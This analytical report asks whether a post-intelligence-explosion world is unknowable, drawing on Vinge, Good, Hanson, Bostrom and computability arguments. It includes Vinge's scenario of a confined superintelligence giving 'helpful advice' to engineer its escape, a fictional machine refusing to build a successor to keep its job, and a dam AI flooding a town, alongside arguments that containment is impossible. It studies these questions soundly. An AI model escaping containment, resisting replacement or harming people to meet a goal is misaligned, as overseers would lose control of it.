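# Whether the world after an intelligence explosion is unknowable, and whether that depends on superintelligence being irrational

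## What is said to be unknowable, and the objection from rationality

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that people today cannot know what the world will be like after machines begin to design still smarter machines. This report calls his view the unknowability claim. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave the name "Singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and expected our existing models of the future to fail at that point. His reasons rest mostly on comparisons between people and animals.

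One reply, the irrationality objection, is that this makes the machines sound too much like us. People surprise each other because they act against their own interests or want something nobody suspected. A machine that did neither would reliably do what its operators wanted, so the future should then be easier to foresee. Whether the objection works depends on what people would fail to know and on what "rational" means.

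### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Both sides start from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Later writers usually say "superintelligence", meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

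Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than any person can. People designed it, and if it was the best they could do, it can build something better than itself. Its successor can do the same with more ability, and so can the successor's successor. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

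That condition limits only the pleasant consequence, that people can stop inventing and leave the work to machines. The explosion goes ahead whether the machine is docile or not. The control it describes is also odd, because the machine has to supply the method. People would need the machine's cooperation before they could control it, and would have to understand its instructions well enough to carry them out. Vinge quoted the passage and doubted that such a machine would be humanity's tool at all.

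Good's argument also depends on an assumption he left implicit. For the explosion to continue, each gain in intelligence has to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this assumption when he restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010), and called it the proportionality thesis.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that such growth would not last because good ideas get harder to find, physical limits intervene, and a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. He also notes that in fields from chess to weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. He concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs far stronger evidence than its leading defenders have offered.

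By December 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. They also wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of the research used to build their successors.

So machines have begun to do the work that Good assigned to them, but that alone cannot show that the gains would compound for as long as his argument requires. If an explosion does happen, what could people know about it beforehand?

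### Four things that might be unknown

The phrase "what will happen" is too loose because it covers both the next action and the outcome, and either can be predictable when the other is not. Stockfish, for example, is a chess program that beats every human player. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that someone playing against Stockfish cannot predict its moves, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but can easily predict who will win. Conversely, a novice watching a forced recapture may see exactly which move is coming and have no idea who is ahead.

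A third thing may also be unknown, which is *what is possible at all*. Chess players know the rules of their game, but nobody has a complete list of what physics allows. A physician in 1700 could have confidently predicted that people would keep trying to cure infections, but would not have thought of antibiotics. Good's own ignorance was partly of this kind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to run on a vast artificial neural network and to learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does. But of the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

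Another thing said to be unknowable is *what the new world would be like to live in or understand*. Good expected the explosion to transform society in "an unimaginable way", though a person could know many facts about a world they were unable to imagine. Understanding can also fail without an intelligence explosion. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good suggested that we would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when it had made a decision whose logic its designers did not fully understand. The designers know what the machine decided, and the decision may be excellent, but they cannot fully explain why the machine made it.

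Good was also unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, he proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or might make humans redundant.

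Any of these things can be hard to predict without being unknowable. If something is merely hard to predict, more evidence or a better theory would help, and forecasters can give odds in the meantime. If it is unknowable, nothing available to people now would settle the question or even narrow it down. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a borderline case. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes him on what he called singular points, where something rests on a watershed between two valleys and an imperceptible deviation decides which one it enters. Maxwell wrote that prediction there "becomes impossible", but an observer can still narrow the outcome to two valleys.

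Not all supporters of the unknowability claim have meant that nothing can be known. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis*, an entry on a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, describes the view that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of other technologies are not, and adds that the usual argument for this view does not rule out every prediction. In a 1998 discussion on the Extropians email list, Vinge spoke of progress that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the same discussion, in a post on Vinge's timing claims, that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. So even if the objection refutes the claim that nothing can be known, it may not refute the claim that much less can be understood.

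### Rational, self-motivated and controlled

A mind is *rational*, in the sense used here, if it chooses the means that best serve its goals given what it knows. The goals can be anything. Good cited a standard way to make this precise, the recommendation to maximize expected utility. For each action *a* open to it, the mind considers every outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies the probability of that outcome by its utility (how much the mind values it), and adds up the results:

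EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. If it must choose between a certain 10 units of whatever it values and an even chance of 30 units or nothing, it takes the gamble, because the gamble is worth 15 units on average. People often forget Good's qualification that a rational mind must also account for the time and effort that thinking takes. It will therefore sometimes settle for a quick answer, which can be wrong.

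A mind is *irrational* when it passes over an option that its own goals and beliefs favor. Ignorance and strange goals do not make it irrational.

A mind is *self-motivated* if it pursues goals that no person gave it or intended it to have. It is *controlled* if it pursues the goals that its makers or operators intend and lets them correct it. A machine that had the intended goals but blocked every attempt to change them would not be controlled.

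None of this lines up neatly with rationality. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Nobody gave the machine that wish, so it is self-motivated, but given the wish, refusing makes perfect sense. The machine is rational. (Good did not think this would stop the explosion. Such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment.)

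A mind can be controlled and still be irrational. In 1962 Good raised, and half dismissed, the possibility that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be "mentally unbalanced", much as a company can be too large to run well. Suppose such a machine schedules operations for a hospital. Its only aim is the one the staff gave it, and it stops when they tell it to. But it prefers plan A to plan B, plan B to plan C, and plan C to plan A, so its choice depends on the order in which the staff happen to present the plans. The staff therefore cannot rely on the machine, even though they fully control it.

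### The objection in two versions

The irrationality objection is a reconstruction, with premises from several authors who were mostly arguing about something else. The most important premise comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that the fear of AI subjugating humanity confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, he says, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He argues that humans want to dominate their rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains, and that a designed machine need not have this desire.

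In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that an explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". If Anyone Builds It, the site accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that the smarter a machine is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that outcome to be a catastrophe, so they would accept this premise without finding it reassuring.

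One version of the objection concerns irrationality:

1. A rational mind takes the means that best serve its goals, given what it knows.
2. Someone who knows a rational mind's goals and circumstances can therefore work out what it will do, or at least what it will bring about.
3. People are hard to predict because they so often fail to act rationally.
4. A rational superintelligence would not have this failing.
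5. Conclusion: the world after an intelligence explosion is unknowable only if the superintelligence is irrational.

The other concerns motives:

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and brings no particular goals with it.
2. A superintelligence will therefore have the goals its makers intend, unless it comes to have goals of its own.
3. The makers know what they intend, and can correct a controlled machine when it goes astray.
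4. The more capable a mind is, the more reliably it reaches its goals.
5. Conclusion: the world after an intelligence explosion is unknowable only if the superintelligence is self-motivated, and a rational machine under control would make the future more predictable.

Neither version is strong on its own. An observer who knows that a mind is rational still doesn't know what it wants, so the argument about irrationality works only for someone who already knows the mind's goals, and that knowledge is supposed to come from the argument about motives. The argument about motives in turn assumes that the machine pursues its goals competently, which the hospital scheduler does not. The objection is most plausible when it combines the two and holds that the future is unknowable only if the superintelligence is irrational or self-motivated.

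Even then, the claim is conditional, and someone who accepts it may still doubt that a superintelligence would be rational. Damien Sullivan made a similar point on the Extropians email list. He observed that people misspeak, contradict themselves and talk faster than they think, so linking minds directly would not guarantee "pure sanity and rationality".

The phrase "at least what it will bring about" also weakens the premise considerably, from predicting actions to predicting outcomes. Stockfish supports the premise if we want to predict the result of the game, but refutes it if we want to predict the next move. Knowing a machine's goals may also help very little in predicting what is possible at all. A physician in 1700 knew what later doctors would be trying to do, but that would hardly have helped him predict which treatments were possible.

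"Only if" is a strong claim because it requires irrationality and unintended motives to be the only sources of unknowability. Maxwell's watershed is another source, and it involves no mind.

The argument about motives also has a gap, which one of Pinker's own examples illustrates. Engineers tell an AI system to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town to do so. The system need not be irrational, since the flood may be the best means to its goal, and it is not self-motivated, because people gave it that goal. But it is plainly not doing what they intended. Pinker considers such scenarios self-refuting. He thinks that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would test it before handing over control, and that a machine so brilliant would not make elementary blunders of misunderstanding. His point about testing is fair, but his point about blunders is hard to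 reconcile with his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence, because a machine could fully understand that the engineers did not want a flood and have no goal that counted against causing one.

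## Vinge's argument for unknowability and the replies of 1998

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the longer version of his essay, Vinge (1993) expected that people would not understand the world a superintelligence would make, even if it wanted only what they wanted. He imagined a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant the owner's every safe wish and have 99.9 percent of its time left over. People would then live among benevolent gods, in "a new universe we never really understood".

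This machine is controlled, and nothing suggests that it is irrational. So if Vinge was right about it, the irrationality objection fails, at least as far as understanding goes. The objection does better on outcomes, since Vinge predicted that the wishes would come true. Vinge's passage is only an aside in a discussion of safety rules, though, and the reason the owners would understand so little has to come from the rest of his case.

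### Speed and the "opaque wall"

Animals adapt to new problems mostly through natural selection, which tests variations in the real world over generations. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that a machine that ran such simulations much faster than people do would open a period as different from human history as people are from the lower animals. It would also use some of its speed to build smarter machines, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded".

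Vinge didn't list the models, but any forecast that extrapolates from history would qualify, because history contains no mind smarter than a human one. In 1998 he explained that he liked the word "singularity" for its use in general relativity, where it suggests a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. The metaphor is milder than it sounds, because it allows that such a description exists, even if people don't have it yet.

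Vinge's argument also applies to a perfectly rational machine that only carries out its owners' instructions, because such a machine would run its simulations just as fast and history would be just as poor a guide to what came next. The argument does assume that thinking speed is what limits progress, and Hanson gave two reasons to doubt this. Progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while brains ran at the same speed. During the twentieth century, processors became vastly faster, but progress didn't speed up much. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, replied that the world might still have too little computing power for it to matter, and that computers would outweigh brains within a few decades.

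Hanson also noticed how much Vinge's claim depends on timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that nobody can easily picture what our descendants will have made of the world in a billion years. Vinge thought the world would probably become that hard to picture within a few years. On this reading, the world after an intelligence explosion is hard to foresee for the same reason that the very distant future is, and the claim is radical only in how soon it expects this to happen.

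Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel the problem, because they write specific stories about what technology may do. They met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman minds millions of years away, but honest extrapolation now put those minds only decades away, so even a story about an empire of a few planets ought to include posthumans. Max More recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge avoided this problem in his own novels by dividing the galaxy into "zones of thought". In the Slow Zone, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, and the characters stay human enough to write about.

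This is decent evidence that such stories are hard to write, but a novel needs an unusual amount of detail, down to what each character says. Knowing only whether people would still exist would be much more important than knowing those details.

Contrary to the irrationality objection, rationality also makes a superhuman character much harder to write. Anyone can invent a superhuman lunatic, but a writer has to think of the brilliant decisions that a rational superhuman keeps making. Later authors generalized this difficulty as Vinge's Principle.

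### The goldfish

The animals in Vinge's 1993 essay are rabbits, robins, chimpanzees and a dog, not the goldfish that people usually remember from his argument. He notes that humans are not the tools of the first three, and uses the dog to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, and plainly expected the answer no. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind.

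More quotes a statement in which Vinge compares Mark Twain with a goldfish. It must date from around 1997, since Vinge imagines bringing them both forward to that year. You could explain to Twain in a day or two how the world works, and he would probably love it, but a goldfish given the same tour would remain "permanently clueless". People have so far been able to understand the changes that technology brings, as Twain could, but Vinge thought that the Singularity would leave them as unable to understand the world as the goldfish.

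The comparison concerns understanding much more than prediction. A goldfish can learn when its food arrives without knowing what a shop is. Its owner could be perfectly rational, hide nothing and care only about goldfish, and the fish would still understand no more. If people stood in the same relation to a superintelligence, making it rational and obedient would not help them understand it.

### Minds that copy, merge and change size

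Vinge's remaining argument concerns the nature of a strongly superhuman mind. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and this keeps their minds separate. Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at varying rates, some far higher than ours. Pieces of a self could then be copied and merged, and a self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He doubted that our ideas of good and evil would fit the new era, because they assume separate minds that stay the same. He wrote that the era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be".

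Even one person who simply kept growing would become hard to recognize. In Kelly's (1995) *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary*, Vinge compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye turns the water in a bathtub blue and leaves some blue in a swimming pool. Toward the end of time, the person's essence would be like a thimble of dye in the Atlantic.

Merging minds are a problem for the irrationality objection because the formula for expected utility assumes one agent with one set of values. Suppose two machines merge, one valuing forests three times as much as factories and the other valuing factories three times as much as forests. The merged machine could be rational with any weighting in between, so an observer who knew both sets of goals still wouldn't know what it would pursue. If the machines' operators intended neither the merger nor the compromise, the result is a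 self-motivated mind made out of two controlled ones. A defender of the objection can reply that controlled machines would not merge without permission, which seems right, but then the forecast depends on what people would permit.

Vinge's fears about human survival do depend on motives. To show that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up, he asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to bring about an escape. This is persuasive partly because any reader would want to get out. A machine without that wish might give helpful advice without trying to escape. Vinge also doubted that control would last because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favor people who built less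 restricted machines. So the danger in his essay comes mostly from unintended motives or from rivalry between people, while most of the incomprehensibility comes from speed and the kind of mind involved.

### Predictions that the critics would still make

Vinge made his boldest statement in the *Wired* interview, where he told Kelly that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Several critics objected to that sentence. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good. Thirteen did, though Good did not, and Vinge answered each of them. In September 1998 the argument moved to the Extropians list for two weeks. Eight of the commentators later reappeared in a book chapter of the same title by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

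The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that the word "singularity" covered three different claims. Tim Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an essay against the term, quotes his definitions. "Verticality" means that technology at some point develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" means that people create superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" means that beyond some date we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, and Bostrom was not at all sure that the third would hold. He also pointed out that if it did, there would be no reason to try to steer the Singularity, because nobody could tell which direction was better. That is a good reason to hope that Unpredictability is false, but it isn't evidence against it.

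His better argument was to make some predictions. He was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This conflicted with another of Vinge's remarks to Kelly, which suggested that we see no sign of aliens because advanced civilizations become too weird to interact with. A civilization expanding that fast would be hard to miss, however weird it was. In his replies, Vinge conceded that civilizations destroying themselves would better explain why we see no aliens.

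Bostrom also predicted that if many independent agents competed after the Singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable. He suspected there might not be many such agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the Singularity, went further in his comment and wondered whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one distinguishable agent.

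The first prediction assumes a superintelligence that wants more matter and energy than it can find at home, and the second assumes that it is economically rational. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, had objected to such assumptions in a paper of Hanson's that derived predictions about the same era mathematically. He admired the reasoning, but said that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motivations. Bostrom's predictions therefore give the irrationality objection some support. We can say something about the future if we assume that the machines are rational and want certain things, but his two forecasts have little support without those assumptions.

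They are also very coarse. Bostrom thought that the values of a superintelligence's creators might narrow the outcome further, but he admitted that someone who knew those values exactly might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would serve them best, and might have no idea what living in that world would feel like. He conceded that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even if we could predict much of what they did.

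The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unknowable" could mean, and concluded that Vinge must mean "unpredictable". For Nielsen, we can predict the future to some degree whenever we have grounds for giving different possibilities different probabilities. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the American presidential election of 1996, for example, but anyone following the campaign could give Clinton a very high probability. Complete unpredictability is a demanding condition by this standard, because with four possible outcomes, a forecaster would need to have no reason to give any of them more or less than 25 percent. The standard is limited, though, because forecasters can only weigh possibilities that someone has thought of, and a physician in 1700 could not have given antibiotics a probability.

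Nielsen's most useful suggestion was to identify what can be ruled out. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which makes such signals very unlikely to be possible. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, but no one had noticed the limit for half a century. Nielsen also mentioned a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the input is a short description of an enormous logic circuit and the task is to find the circuit's output. Mathematicians have proved that no conventional computer, however intelligent, can solve this problem efficiently in general.

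These limits apply to every mind, rational or irrational, obedient or not, so they give us some knowledge of the world after an intelligence explosion that does not depend on the irrationality objection. But Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which is what most people would want to know about. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford insisted that posthumans would still have to obey the laws of the universe, Vinge answered that some of the barriers we think are immutable may be our own misconceptions. He did accept that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

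### Whether people are in the goldfish's position

Hanson objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison, which seems to rank creatures by intelligence and assume that none can understand another far above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they appear incapable of any abstract comprehension. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. People are general systems, and Hanson noted that even some "really stupid" computer programs can deal with almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. When a subject is too complicated for one person, a group can often manage it together.

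He therefore saw "a fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, as it always has, rather than a wall. Tyler similarly argues in his essay that some things are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable for billions of years, so prediction as a whole does not break down on a particular date. Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. He thought most people had already lost sight of where civilization was going.

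Hanson's argument about language is a strong reply to "permanently clueless", but it works best when someone is there to explain. Mark Twain could understand 1997 because his hosts lived in it, but nobody in 1880 could have given him the same tour. If people are like Twain, a patient superintelligence could explain its world to them afterwards, but they might still be unable to work out much of it beforehand. Hanson thought people could develop the necessary concepts themselves, and cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. But quantum computers follow from physics that people already knew, and nobody can say in advance whether the best way to build a mind will also follow from known physics.

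Damien Sullivan made the most ambitious version of the case, in reply to Yudkowsky's view that superhuman "Powers" would be beyond human comprehension. It rests on a result from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure that any other computer can, so long as it has enough time and memory. Sullivan argued as follows:

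1. People seem to be universal Turing machines, or at least able to act like them.
2. As far as anyone knows, the universe behaves like a very complicated clock with some dice in it, and so poses no problem (apart from why it exists) that such a machine could not work through.
3. A superintelligence may have more memory and more speed, but that only makes it a bigger computer of the same kind.
4. So a broad-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything that it could.

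On this view, the gap between people and a superintelligence is like the gap between an old processor and a newer one. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence of another such difference above human intelligence. He imagined a being born knowing our most advanced theorems. Dogs probably have an innate grasp of small numbers and can't get beyond them. People can, by abstraction, and he thought abstraction could also let them understand whatever the imagined being found obvious.

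The weak point is "enough time". Vinge's imprisoned mind thinks a million times faster than its masters, so a person retracing one day of its thinking step by step would need more than 2,700 years. Another post on the list, also headed *Re: The Singularity*, argues that people could understand a superintelligence in principle and eventually in detail, but concedes that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time they reached it. Its example is an old chip trying to crack codes that a much newer chip changes every day.

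A person can also carry out a procedure without understanding it. A patient clerk with a rulebook and enough paper could work through a chess program's calculations and arrive at a superb move without seeing why it was superb. Universality implies that the clerk can finish the calculations, but he may learn nothing about chess from them. And if the unknowability claim is about what people can know before the event, an understanding that takes thousands of years comes too late.

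Finney made a weaker claim than Sullivan. People often said that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects, which understand nothing about us. Finney replied that insects probably understand nothing at all, so the comparison tells us little until we find something that insects do in place of understanding. He suggested that they have a working model of the world. A butterfly flees from large animals, which is a sound policy toward people, since some people catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and roaches have models of us good enough to let them live on us or in our houses. None of these insects has any idea what a person is thinking, but their models work fairly well at the level of detail that matters to them. People might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about posthumans while understanding nearly nothing of their thoughts.

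Finney's point is right but limited, since a butterfly's policy doesn't help it when people plow up the meadow. Insects also got their models through natural selection, over many generations in which those with bad policies died. People will have no such history to draw on when they first meet a superintelligence.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In earlier conversations, Vinge noticed, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Now the most common criticism was of his claim of unknowability. He retreated to the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which he called "still very credible". Most of his critics could accept this, since it is compatible with Bostrom's expanding sphere, Nielsen's physical limits and even Hanson's fog.

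But Vinge did not abandon the strong claim. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. He relied instead on an intuition, which drew partly on comparisons with distributed computer systems and partly on the thought that higher technologies might allow what Hanson, quoting him, called "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. He acknowledged that these points depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like.

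Vinge had also come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions from what an immense unconscious organization sent up to it, and would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He called this "fairly imaginable". The creature's reasons would still be difficult to follow, since the self-aware part might not know them either.

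Vinge came closest to the irrationality objection when he discussed how engineers would build such systems. If powerful machines were on the way, he expected their designs to become less deterministic and more biological, with some of an animal's unpredictability. He thought people would accept this even where lives were at stake, because the biological approach would probably be more reliable for very large systems. People had trusted animals with their lives before, he noted, giving Lassie as an example. So he expected the systems' behavior to be unpredictable in its details but dependable in its results.

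Hanson begged Vinge to rebuke the fans who used "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the change came slowly, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge ranked the ways things might go. He put a very rapid takeoff through finely distributed computer networks first, and no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software, second. By Nielsen's standard this ranking is prediction, although it mostly covers how the Singularity might arrive rather than life afterwards. Hanson then gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when we get superhumans.

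Vinge continued to describe the future as unknowable after this concession. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, after he had retired from teaching, he again called the world after the Singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people before it. In the 2008 interview that Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and used the goldfish analogy again. Danaylov (2012), in *The Singularity and Schools*, quotes him still speaking of "vast and unknowable change".

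In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that an explosion is likely, but decline to predict what happens beyond about 1,000 times the human level. That limit is far beyond Vinge's, which is the point where superhuman intelligence first appears. They presumably chose the figure because they weren't confident about predictions beyond it, as nobody has shown that comprehension stops at any particular multiple.

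### How far the analogies reach

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for the weeks after the Singularity. One problem with this is that many different analogies are available. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, he observed that people fear the posthuman era because they reason from how humans treat animals. He preferred to reason from bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria swap genes across a vast range of types, so a solution that loses in one place can survive in another. When a corporation fails, its people and much of its knowledge usually carry on elsewhere. Based on these cases, he described a future in which losers keep taking part, and minds join to work on a hard problem and separate again when it suits them.

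So one comparison predicts neglect or cruelty and the other predicts a kind of sharing. Both start from real facts about living things, but neither shows which one a superintelligence would resemble. Knowing its goals might settle that, but we would have to learn them from another source.

The goldfish does prove that one mind can live beside another for years and understand almost nothing about it. To show that people would be in the same position, Vinge needed to identify the cause of the fish's ignorance and show that people have the same defect relative to a superintelligence. Hanson attributed the fish's ignorance to a lack of abstract thought, but people are capable of abstract thought. Vinge suspected that there was a higher threshold, as important as the one between fish and people, but he could not describe it. This is weak evidence against him, because a creature below such a threshold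 might be unable to describe it. Sullivan was confident that no such threshold existed, but he added as a corollary that he might never know if he was wrong.

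## Formal arguments that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

Vinge offered only analogies to support his view that people could not follow a superintelligence. Other writers have tried to prove it, or something close to it. If one of their proofs worked without assuming that the superintelligence was irrational or self-motivated, the irrationality objection would fail, at least for whatever the proof covered.

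### Copying a better player

The simplest of these arguments is now called Vinge's Principle. According to the entry of that name on Arbital, a reference site about AI safety, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who always knew Deep Blue's next move could play just as well by copying it. So anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do cannot always predict its moves unaided. A machine that designs a smarter successor is in the same position, and has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

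The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. Conclusion: no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

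He means this to hold even if the person knows the machine's final goals. The proof requires the machine to be good at what it does, but not to be irrational or self-motivated. If a chess program always made the legal move nearest the left edge of the board, someone could predict it perfectly without being any better at chess, so there would be no contradiction. According to the irrationality objection, competence makes a machine more predictable, but in this proof it is an obstacle to prediction.

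However, the proof shows only that a person cannot predict *every* decision, which is much weaker than its conclusion suggests. The person might still predict nearly all of them. Someone who foresaw 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves in a game could lose by guessing the other one wrong. Yampolskiy accepts this and says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He also suggests, though only as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, which would be a much stronger claim.

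Step 3 also leaves out how long the prediction takes. A commenter on Arbital's entry points out that people could work out Deep Blue's moves on paper, like the clerk with the rulebook, but hardly anyone would call someone who took a century over each move as smart as Deep Blue. Help from machines causes a similar problem. A person who runs a second copy of a chess program, with the same settings, can know each move in advance without being any good at chess. Doing this with a superintelligence would mean running a second superintelligence. If an honest machine announced its plans, nobody would need a copy. Arbital's version avoids these cases by requiring the person to predict "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof has no such condition.

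Finally, some domains are simple enough that a smarter mind can be predicted. In tic-tac-toe, if one player threatens to complete a line and only one square blocks it, a child can predict where a superintelligence that wants to avoid losing will play. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. The irrationality objection is right about such cases, because only a machine that is irrational or has some other aim would surprise the child, but few important decisions are this simple.

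Even in hard domains, the proof covers only decisions. As an agent gets stronger, people can become less sure of its actions but more sure of the outcome, which is called Vingean uncertainty. So Yampolskiy has shown at most that some of a superintelligence's decisions would surprise an unaided person.

### Programs that no program can check

More rigorous arguments come from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then runs forever if the procedure predicts it will halt, and halts if the procedure predicts it will run forever. The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program.

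In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly all questions about a program's behavior. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to safety:

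1. Take any program and any input. Write a new program that runs the old one on that input and then, if the old one halts, does something that harms people.
2. The new program harms people if and only if the old one halts.
3. So a procedure that could determine whether any program will harm people could also determine whether any program will halt.
4. No procedure can do that.
5. So no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people.
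6. A superintelligence must be able to run any program.
7. Conclusion: no procedure can guarantee to contain a superintelligence.

The argument is sound as far as step 5. It doesn't depend on irrationality or motives, because the program in step 1 has no goals and need not be intelligent.

A limit that holds for programs in general need not apply to a particular superintelligence. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden point out that engineers need to check only the program they have built, so they don't need a procedure that works for every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

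An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used has since shown that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes as many symbols on a blank tape as any program of its size can before halting. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 nobody knew whether the record holder among programs with five internal states was a busy beaver, because about 40 other programs had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question with a computer-checked proof.

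Sevilla and Burden also reject the idea that a machine able to run any program is as unpredictable as an arbitrary program. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing what to work on. Sevilla and Burden expect a superintelligence to choose routines that are likely to finish and to help it solve its problems. This gives the irrationality objection some support, because a machine that ran arbitrary programs would be harder to predict than one that ran only useful ones.

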